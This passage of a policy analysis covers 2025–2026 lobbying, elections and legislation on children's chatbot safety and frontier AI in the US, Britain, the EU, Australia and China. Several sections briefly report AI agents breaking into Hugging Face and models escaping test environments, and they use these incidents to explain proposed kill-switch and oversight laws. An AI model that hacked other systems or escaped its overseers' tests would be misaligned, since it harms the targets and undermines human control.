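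Some of the publicity gave them reason to think so. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which defends HB 286, explains that the bill largely copied SB 53 and that child safety was its main addition. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation announced the dispute under the title *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* (MacKenzie). The statement described child safety plans, whistleblower protection and cybersecurity, but not catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, which much of the bill was about.

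Supporters can answer that the children's provisions were real and that the hurried testing Fiefia complained of makes both risks worse. Melissa McKay, a children's advocate at the Child First Policy Center, blamed the bill's failure on the White House memo, not on the bill's wider scope. A January poll that Deseret News obtained found that more than 90 per cent of Utah voters supported every component of the bill. If so, the frontier provisions were popular too and hardly needed the children's provisions as cover. However, polls that describe a bill's provisions one by one rarely test the arguments against them.

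Child safety advocates make a similar accusation against the industry. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project says technology companies promote weak chatbot bills and present them as protection for children because the issue is popular. She bases this on a group of bills that Google supported.

### Google and the chatbot bills

In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law but added protections for companies. The bills in every state but Georgia exempted chatbots built into another service, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. The exemption could spare companies such as Google and Meta, which build chatbots into their existing products. A rule that covers a small companion app but not a chatbot inside a popular social network would leave out many of the children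 it is meant to protect.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording of the six bills suggests coordination but doesn't prove that Google drafted them all, since legislators often copy one another. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill, though Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that the company was still seeking exemptions while it helped to write the rules.

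Transformer expected Nebraska's LB 1185 to die in committee, but the bill's chatbot proposal became law as part of LB 525. Google supported the proposal, but that doesn't show that the company arranged this outcome. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance worries that legislators who pass such bills will feel they have "fixed the problem". If he is right, a weak chatbot law could prevent a stronger law for children as easily as it could prevent a law on frontier AI.

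### The other companies and their trade groups

Anthropic has supported frontier laws more consistently than OpenAI. It gave tentative support to an amended SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and backed both the combined bill and its successor in Illinois. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, in August 2025, was lobbying with Meta and Google to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). It said it was "really pleased" with a clause in SB 53 that lets California accept a federal reporting system in place of its own, but this was not an endorsement of the bill. In 2026 OpenAI moved towards regulation on both subjects, supporting the Illinois frontier law and, after its ballot measure, Adam's Law.

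The trade groups have been steadier opponents. TechNet fought California's AB 1064 and criticised the audits in Illinois's frontier law. NetChoice objected to Illinois's chatbot bill. It generally supported the federal draft on frontier models but, according to Roll Call, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped lead the American Innovators Network, which asked Governor Newsom to veto both of California's chatbot bills in 2025. The firm also backed Leading the Future, the election group that campaigned against Bores over the RAISE Act.

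Lima-Strong found in state filings that the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, while the trade association CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The four industry groups outspent the two children's advocates by about five to one, but all of these totals include work on other bills. They are far too small to confirm Common Sense Media's charge of a "multimillion-dollar" campaign against AB 1064, though the charge could still be true because the filings leave out the busiest months and anything the companies spent themselves.

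### The super PACs and Alex Bores

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). A rival network, Public First, followed some months later and favours tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

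Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and groups on the other side spent $19 million to support him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Her $27 million total is higher than Sledge's, probably because it includes groups outside the two networks. City & State (2026) put the support at around $18 million, including spending by a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic.

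Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher led by 39 per cent to 35 (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Lasher also benefited from $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put into a super PAC supporting him (Campbell and Wuthmann, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, 2026).

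Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the defeat was not a vote against frontier rules. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that on protecting children, jobs or the environment, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. That may be so, but Calvin's side had also spent more than twice as much as its opponents, and nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from that of the spending.

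The industry's donors targeted Bores in the race because of the RAISE Act, though he was also sponsoring New York's strict chatbot bill for minors. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million go into attacks on the sponsor of a frontier AI law might well prefer to write chatbot bills, though there is no direct evidence that the spending had this effect.

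Both networks largely avoided close contests in November. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. He attributes the caution to public anger over data centres and jobs, a different grievance from child safety or catastrophic risk. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put total spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, about $170 million of it from cryptocurrency, and found that most of the money in competitive races backed losers.

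### Where their interests part

Age checks matter much more to children's groups than to frontier safety groups. Hawaii's chatbot bill required extra disclosures only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition calls such wording a loophole, because a company can suspect that a user is a child without having been told. Bagchi replies that even this wording could push companies to collect more data to verify ages. Frontier safety groups don't need to take a side on age checks, because the duties they want depend on the size of the model.

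Children's advocates disagreed with the companies over bans for minors, and for a time with Padilla as well. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's paediatricians withdrew their support for his weakened SB 243. The paediatricians feared that the bill would "mislead parents" into thinking their children were safe. Two people told Lima-Strong that the amendments followed consultation with Newsom's office, which suggests that Padilla was trying to avoid a veto. Some consumer groups dislike the focus on minors. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model text from the privacy organisation EPIC and its allies, would protect users of every age.

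Lawsuits are a more likely source of conflict between the two movements. SB 53 and Utah's combined bill left enforcement of their main duties to state officials, and frontier safety groups supported both. Families want the right to sue, and the public seems to agree. About nine in ten Americans supported that right for severe harm to children in Institute for Family Studies polling cited by Model Republic. Companies strongly oppose it. The American Innovators Network told Newsom that even the weakened SB 243 invited "speculative lawsuits" that small firms could not afford. A frontier group that needs a company's support can give up private lawsuits without losing much, but a bereaved parent would lose the main way to hold that company to account.

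Both movements oppose the preemption of state AI laws for now. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on such laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised her draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it because of its effect on the states. In return for accepting preemption, the catastrophic-risk movement would probably want strong federal audits, while the child-safety movement would probably want strict rules to protect children.

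Google's federal proposals offer children's groups little, and much less than California's Adam's Law already requires. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards for minors, and a pause and referral when a user asks about self-harm.

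## What happened when catastrophic risk returned to the agenda in 2026?

Two events in 2026 turned Washington's attention back to catastrophic risk. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By early December members of Congress had proposed the strongest frontier safety rules yet, but none had become law. Most of these proposals grew out of the two incidents and earlier frontier laws, with some help from politicians and groups who also worked on child safety. Chatbots were still one of the busiest subjects in state AI law when these events happened, and attention to them did not fall afterward.

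### Mythos and the break-in

In March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. By June it had changed its mind about some oversight, and President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of frontier models, Roll Call reported. Mythos is the likeliest reason for the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. It came between the two announcements, and even opponents of regulation tend to treat hacking as a matter of national security.

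Some members of Congress were moving in the same direction. Lori Trahan cited Mythos when she backed the draft Great American AI Act in early June. On 25 June a House member introduced a bill that would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Both came before the break-in, so the break-in did not start the revival.

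The break-in gave supporters of frontier rules, who had only had forecasts since 2023, a real case of one company's AI agents attacking another company. It was far from a catastrophe, but it made the danger much harder to call hypothetical, roughly as Meta's internal rules had done for the dangers child safety advocates warned about.

Two bipartisan bills appeared in the House on 23 July. One was the FRONTIER Act. The other, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented Lieu's bill as a response to the hack.

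### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, based the FRONTIER Act on the frontier sections of their June draft, after seven weeks of revisions. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill would require every developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The very largest, about five companies, would need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

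As in the June draft, a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill also went further than any state frontier law by giving the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and then for 90 more, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had left the decision to shut a model down largely to its developer. Each violation of the federal bill could cost $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation.

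The under secretary's position was weaker than this suggests. The bill provided no power to demand documents after an incident. Even with subpoenas, California's attorney general has struggled to get a full account from OpenAI. The bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protection, which might have exposed such documents.

Specialists in AI policy liked the new bill much more than the draft. Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better". Both still wanted changes, and another group asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A sponsor's collection of praise leaves out the bill's opponents, but Bullock's change of mind is informative because he had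 criticised the earlier text in detail.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The Senate's duty of care

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a frontier AI bill within a week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

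*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the senators' draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), aides and lobbyists said the Commerce Secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. All these terms come from unnamed people close to the talks, and the senators had not published a text that would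 confirm them.

The state frontier laws mainly hold a company to promises it wrote itself, whereas under a duty of care someone else decides whether its precautions were good enough. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" means for a model unlike any before it, and Rozen could not find out how the senators meant to define the term.

The talks took place during a frightening week for the industry. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, partly because people building AI believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI stocks fell worldwide on 14 September. Trump said the same day that the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. Nine days later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a permanent ban on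 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

By 29 September the negotiations had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would act before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz expressed frustration that the parties had not agreed and said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the elections and the new Congress. Stan reported that the main disagreement was over who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons.

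### The accord and an unpublished framework

That same day, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists among the signatories the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Their companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means it is not legally enforceable.

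Also that day, Republican senators blocked one of September's two attempts to fast-track an AI safety bill. Fast-tracking requires every senator's consent, so one objection is enough to stop it, and the failure is little indication of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

The Senate talks had stalled before Trump announced the accord, so the accord did not simply take the place of a law, though it did give opponents of legislation a reason to wait and see. It also allowed for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

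The administration's own approach was becoming less voluntary. It had an unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called this a "de facto" licensing system and complained that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Less than two years after Trump rescinded Biden's reporting rules, his officials were running something closer to the licensing Sam Altman had proposed in 2023, but without a statute or published rules.

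Companies also tried to shape any law that might follow. In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's support for milder state laws was therefore a poor predictor of its position on a strict federal law.

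### California's suit and the bills that followed

On 16 November, before Congress had voted on any of these proposals, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his public nuisance suit against OpenAI over its development and testing of advanced models. If he wins, other states may file similar suits, and companies may come to prefer one federal standard to a series of such cases.

Three days later, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. By then Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government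 block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Regulator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Transparency reports and incident reports; frameworks and audits for larger developers | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
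| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposed; not law |
| Senate draft | Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care; proof of reasonable precautions; government tests | Commerce Secretary | Talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Models must meet government standards; government evaluators work inside companies; liability for harm to third parties | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
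| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff (D) | Government approval before release; evaluation by independent organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licences of 2023, because a company could not release an advanced model without approval, but Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under that act, government staff would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid a company from handing AI research over entirely to AI.

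The SAFE AI Act's major weakness is how slowly most of it would take effect, given that Mythos and the break-in were only three months apart. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the standards would apply from the middle of 2028.

### What the elections change

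Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the November campaigns, so the results are not much of a mandate for any of these bills. But they do change who decides which bills get a vote, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and choose the committee chairs. Cruz will no longer set the Commerce Committee's schedule, and Cantwell, who wanted testing by the national laboratories, is in line to do so.

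Like the children's bills, those in the table that have not become law by then must start again. Trump could veto even a bill that overcame a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Maloy is the only Republican who formally backs any of the three newest proposals.

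### What the new bills owe to child safety

The sponsors' explanations suggest that the incidents prompted the bill. Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. Neither mentioned children in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but child safety is so popular that the sponsors had little reason to hide a concern for it.

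Drafting the FRONTIER Act also would not have required a chatbot law as a model, since much of its text has an obvious origin in earlier frontier proposals. Published frameworks, incident reports and the threshold of 10^26 operations come from the line of proposals that began with Biden's order and SB 1047, and Illinois had already added a yearly outside audit. The Act mainly extends these methods and adds an emergency power.

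The duty of care in the Senate draft is more likely to have been borrowed from child safety legislation. Cruz's committee had approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes a duty of care for social media platforms, five weeks before Rozen reported that the draft applied the same idea to frontier models. Senators who had just defended a duty of care over eating disorders would have found it awkward to reject one over biological weapons. But duty of care is also a basic concept in negligence law. The borrowing is plausible but unproven, because there is no published text of the draft to compare with the Kids Online Safety Act.

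The child safety debate may also have influenced proposals on liability, since Hawley had already applied the families' argument about defective products to rogue agents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The family lawsuits address a different problem, because Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine used the products, whereas Hugging Face was attacked by another company's agents. Public nuisance, the claim in California's suit, is older than either debate. The chatbot lawsuits probably made legislators more comfortable with suing AI companies, but they were not the source of the Act's rule on third parties.

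Some politicians worked on both subjects. Schiff sponsored the SAFE KIDS Act, and both that bill and his MONITOR Act rely on independent outside checks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argued for frontier rules partly from Congress's failure to regulate social media, the same lesson Blumenthal had drawn for chatbots. He also wrote that he had been hearing about AI's existential threat for years, so his work on children does not seem to have led him to frontier models. Cruz took part in the frontier talks while sponsoring a bill on family accounts for chatbots. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, did not lead any of the main federal chatbot bills.

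The child safety movement contributed most clearly through its organisations. On 16 September, Common Sense Media, the youth coalition Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to Senate leaders alongside Encode, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and other frontier safety groups. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They included further rules on children's chatbots only in a list of other measures that deserved attention.

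Children's groups had seldom backed frontier rules for their own sake before. The letter also asks Congress to preserve state laws, which would protect those groups' earlier victories, and signing it required little of them. But its main demands concern frontier models, so it is better evidence of an alliance than their joint opposition to preemption. It also combines the two grievances, accusing AI companies of "releasing products that endanger users" as well as hiding losses of control. The letter came after the break-in and after the senators had begun their talks, so it cannot explain why those talks started.

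Unlike the combined state bills at the start of the year, none of the three newest bills appears to put duties on companies specifically to protect children. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with minors only by exempting state child-protection laws from preemption. No sponsor seems to have explained why the bills leave such duties out, but sponsors may have thought that catastrophic risk could now win support without children's provisions, or that such provisions would bring in a second set of opponents.

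### Did attention to chatbots fall?

Work on chatbots did not slow after July, which suggests that lawmakers could attend seriously to more than one AI risk at a time. Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September, the day Gold reported that the Senate's frontier bill was close. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, citing rogue agents as well as its treatment of children. Hochul signed New York's chatbot law two weeks later and its ban on chatbot toys in November, while senators were still looking for a way to pass children's legislation before the session ended. Work on both subjects grew, at least through the autumn, with the states doing most of the work on chatbots and Congress most of the new work on frontier models.

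In the one documented case of direct competition, Cruz scheduled a committee vote on AI legislation before the August recess and then cancelled it, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, Stan reported. This is what displacement would look like, since a chairman with limited committee time dropped one subject in favor of the other. The delay left little time for the AI legislation before the elections, because the House planned to sit for only one more week and the Senate for three.

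The harm from that decision is harder to establish. Cruz may have cancelled the vote because the AI bill was not ready, and cited child safety because it was a more agreeable reason. The committee had finished with its main children's bills by 5 August, which left September free for the frontier bill, and the senators still could not agree on who should test the models.

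## Did other countries follow the same path?

Governments in Europe, Australia and China also took up chatbots, sexual deepfakes and children's safety in 2025 and 2026. They differ much more on frontier models. The European Union kept its existing binding rules, Britain promised a law but has not passed one, Australia dropped its plan, and China has no close equivalent of a frontier safety law.

### Britain's two promises

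In a single sentence of its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party pledged "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). After Labour won, the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on powerful models. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

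The deepfake promise became law in stages. The Online Safety Act 2023 had already made it a crime to share or threaten to share an intimate deepfake without consent, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create or request one of an adult. The Crime and Policing Act became law at the end of April 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), it criminalises making, adapting or supplying "nudification tools" and requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

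The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a separate offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. This is the nearest Britain has come to a criminal law on AI models themselves. It covers models adapted for that purpose, not general-purpose models that could be dangerous in many ways. A court challenge is holding up Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, but a similar challenge is less of a threat to the British offence because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

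### Chatbots and the under-16s

The Grok scandal exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its output, but generally not one that only generates its own replies. Ofcom, the regulator, could investigate X over Grok's sexualised images but could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way. On 16 February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced plans to close the gap, according to Geo News' *What new AI rules has UK PM Keir Starmer announced*. The Crime and Policing Act allowed ministers to close it through regulations.

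They have not used it yet. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on which services to include, with regulations to follow in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Providers would have to assess how likely their chatbot is to produce illegal material and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

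The power could cover more than most American chatbot laws. Stephenson Harwood notes that ministers can also use it against AI services that help people commit "priority offences", a list that includes terrorism. The consultation covers tools that act on a user's behalf as well as chatbots. A provider might therefore have to consider whether its AI agent could help a terrorist, which comes close to one kind of catastrophic risk. But the government's examples are abuse images and encouragement of suicide. A duty on services offered to the public also would not address a model that escapes during its developer's tests.

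Other measures apply only to children. On 15 June, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s and a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). In July it added mandatory breaks for under-18s using chatbots, without deciding how long or frequent the breaks should be (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Growing up in the online world*, 2026). The same document raised the possibility of barring children from chatbots that give harmful mental health advice.

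Ministers began with social media, putting the under-16 regulations before Parliament on 8 December. These are due to take effect on 26 May 2027, according to *Childhood first* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). The age limit and breaks for chatbots still need separate regulations, which the government promised within a year in its July document. In September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, also promised a law requiring technology companies to build protections against nude images into children's devices, but said she would reconsider if they acted first (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

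### Why Britain has no frontier law

Parliament also continued to consider powerful models, and the House of Commons turned to artificial superintelligence straight after Nandy's statement. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be a real power over frontier AI, but its use would depend on further regulations and a consultation with industry.

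The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps, including no duty to report incidents, no legal right for the state to examine models and no power to halt a release. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and could not require them to let it test a model before release.

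On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI. He said that no country could pass one alone and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

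The fear of losing access to American models has some basis. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked anyone without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so staying unregulated does not guarantee access. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

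Dependence on American models explains why ministers could be bold about companion chatbots but cautious about frontier AI. The government loses little if a companion app leaves Britain, but it may lose advance warning of new hacking abilities if a frontier developer stops sharing its models before release. The two groups overlap, since the proposed chatbot duties would also cover some general assistants from frontier developers, and ministers do not seem to expect those companies to leave.

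There is much less evidence that children's rules used up the time a frontier bill needed. Ministers took their power over chatbots through a bill on crime and policing and left the details to regulations, which need far less parliamentary time than a new Act. By the autumn, Nandy's department was handling online safety while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked with the business department and the Cabinet Office. If overstretched officials had been the main obstacle, dividing the work this way should have helped, although a few months is not long to judge.

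Child safety may have made the lack of a frontier law easier to defend. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited the deepfake ban, the confrontation with Elon Musk and the under-16 ban as proof that the government acts on new harms. He said that no single country could deal with increasingly capable models, but he also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the cyber amendment followed a week later. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, offers a simpler reason for the delay: ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

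### The European Union

The EU regulated frontier models in its 2024 AI Act, before companion chatbots became a major political subject. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

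CSIS concluded that the EU's regime covers more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law. The EU counts large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk, so a developer may have to consider how its model influences lonely users as well as whether it could help with a weapon. American legislators tried to cover both concerns in the combined bills by adding a second set of duties. The European approach is simpler, but a developer could comply by studying manipulation in general while paying little attention to children.

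In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. In May 2026 negotiators agreed on a version that postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The duties on models with systemic risk stayed in place, so, as in Colorado, the setback was to rules on automated decisions rather than catastrophic risk.

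The omnibus also gained a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with a compliance date of 2 December 2026. The Commission had not proposed the ban. Members of the European Parliament and national governments added it after the Grok scandal, which had also led the EU to investigate Grok and X, according to PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'*. The Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules before the scandal, so the ban cannot have caused that delay. Unfinished technical standards and companies' complaints about cost are better explanations.

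The EU has done less on companion chatbots. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines and bans AI that seriously harms people by exploiting age-related vulnerabilities. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

### Australia and China

Australia regulated companion chatbots through industry codes. Companies draft the codes, and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, makes them binding by registering them. The commissioner registered the codes that cover companion chatbots in September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026. A provider whose chatbot could produce sexual material or encourage self-harm must assess that risk and, where it is high, use age checks to keep the material from minors. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The British government's claim that it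 would be the first in the world to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s is doubtful because Australia already had a similar restriction in force.

Australia backed away from new rules for powerful AI models. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory "guardrails", including testing and human oversight, for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left them out and relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it to pause the guardrails because they might slow growth. That advice did not depend on child policy, so Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which began the same month as the plan, may not have displaced the guardrails.

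In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required a special mode for minors, a guardian's consent before a child used a service for emotional companionship, and a human to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. American states adopted several similar measures, although China doesn't have the lawsuits or competitive elections that helped produce them.

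China has no close counterpart to California's SB 53. It requires security assessments for many public chatbots, but these focus on content and social stability. Its voluntary safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control but, unlike the American laws, doesn't require developers to publish plans or report incidents. Pressure from Washington cannot explain this difference, but a desire to keep up with American companies might. The Chinese government has not given that as its reason.

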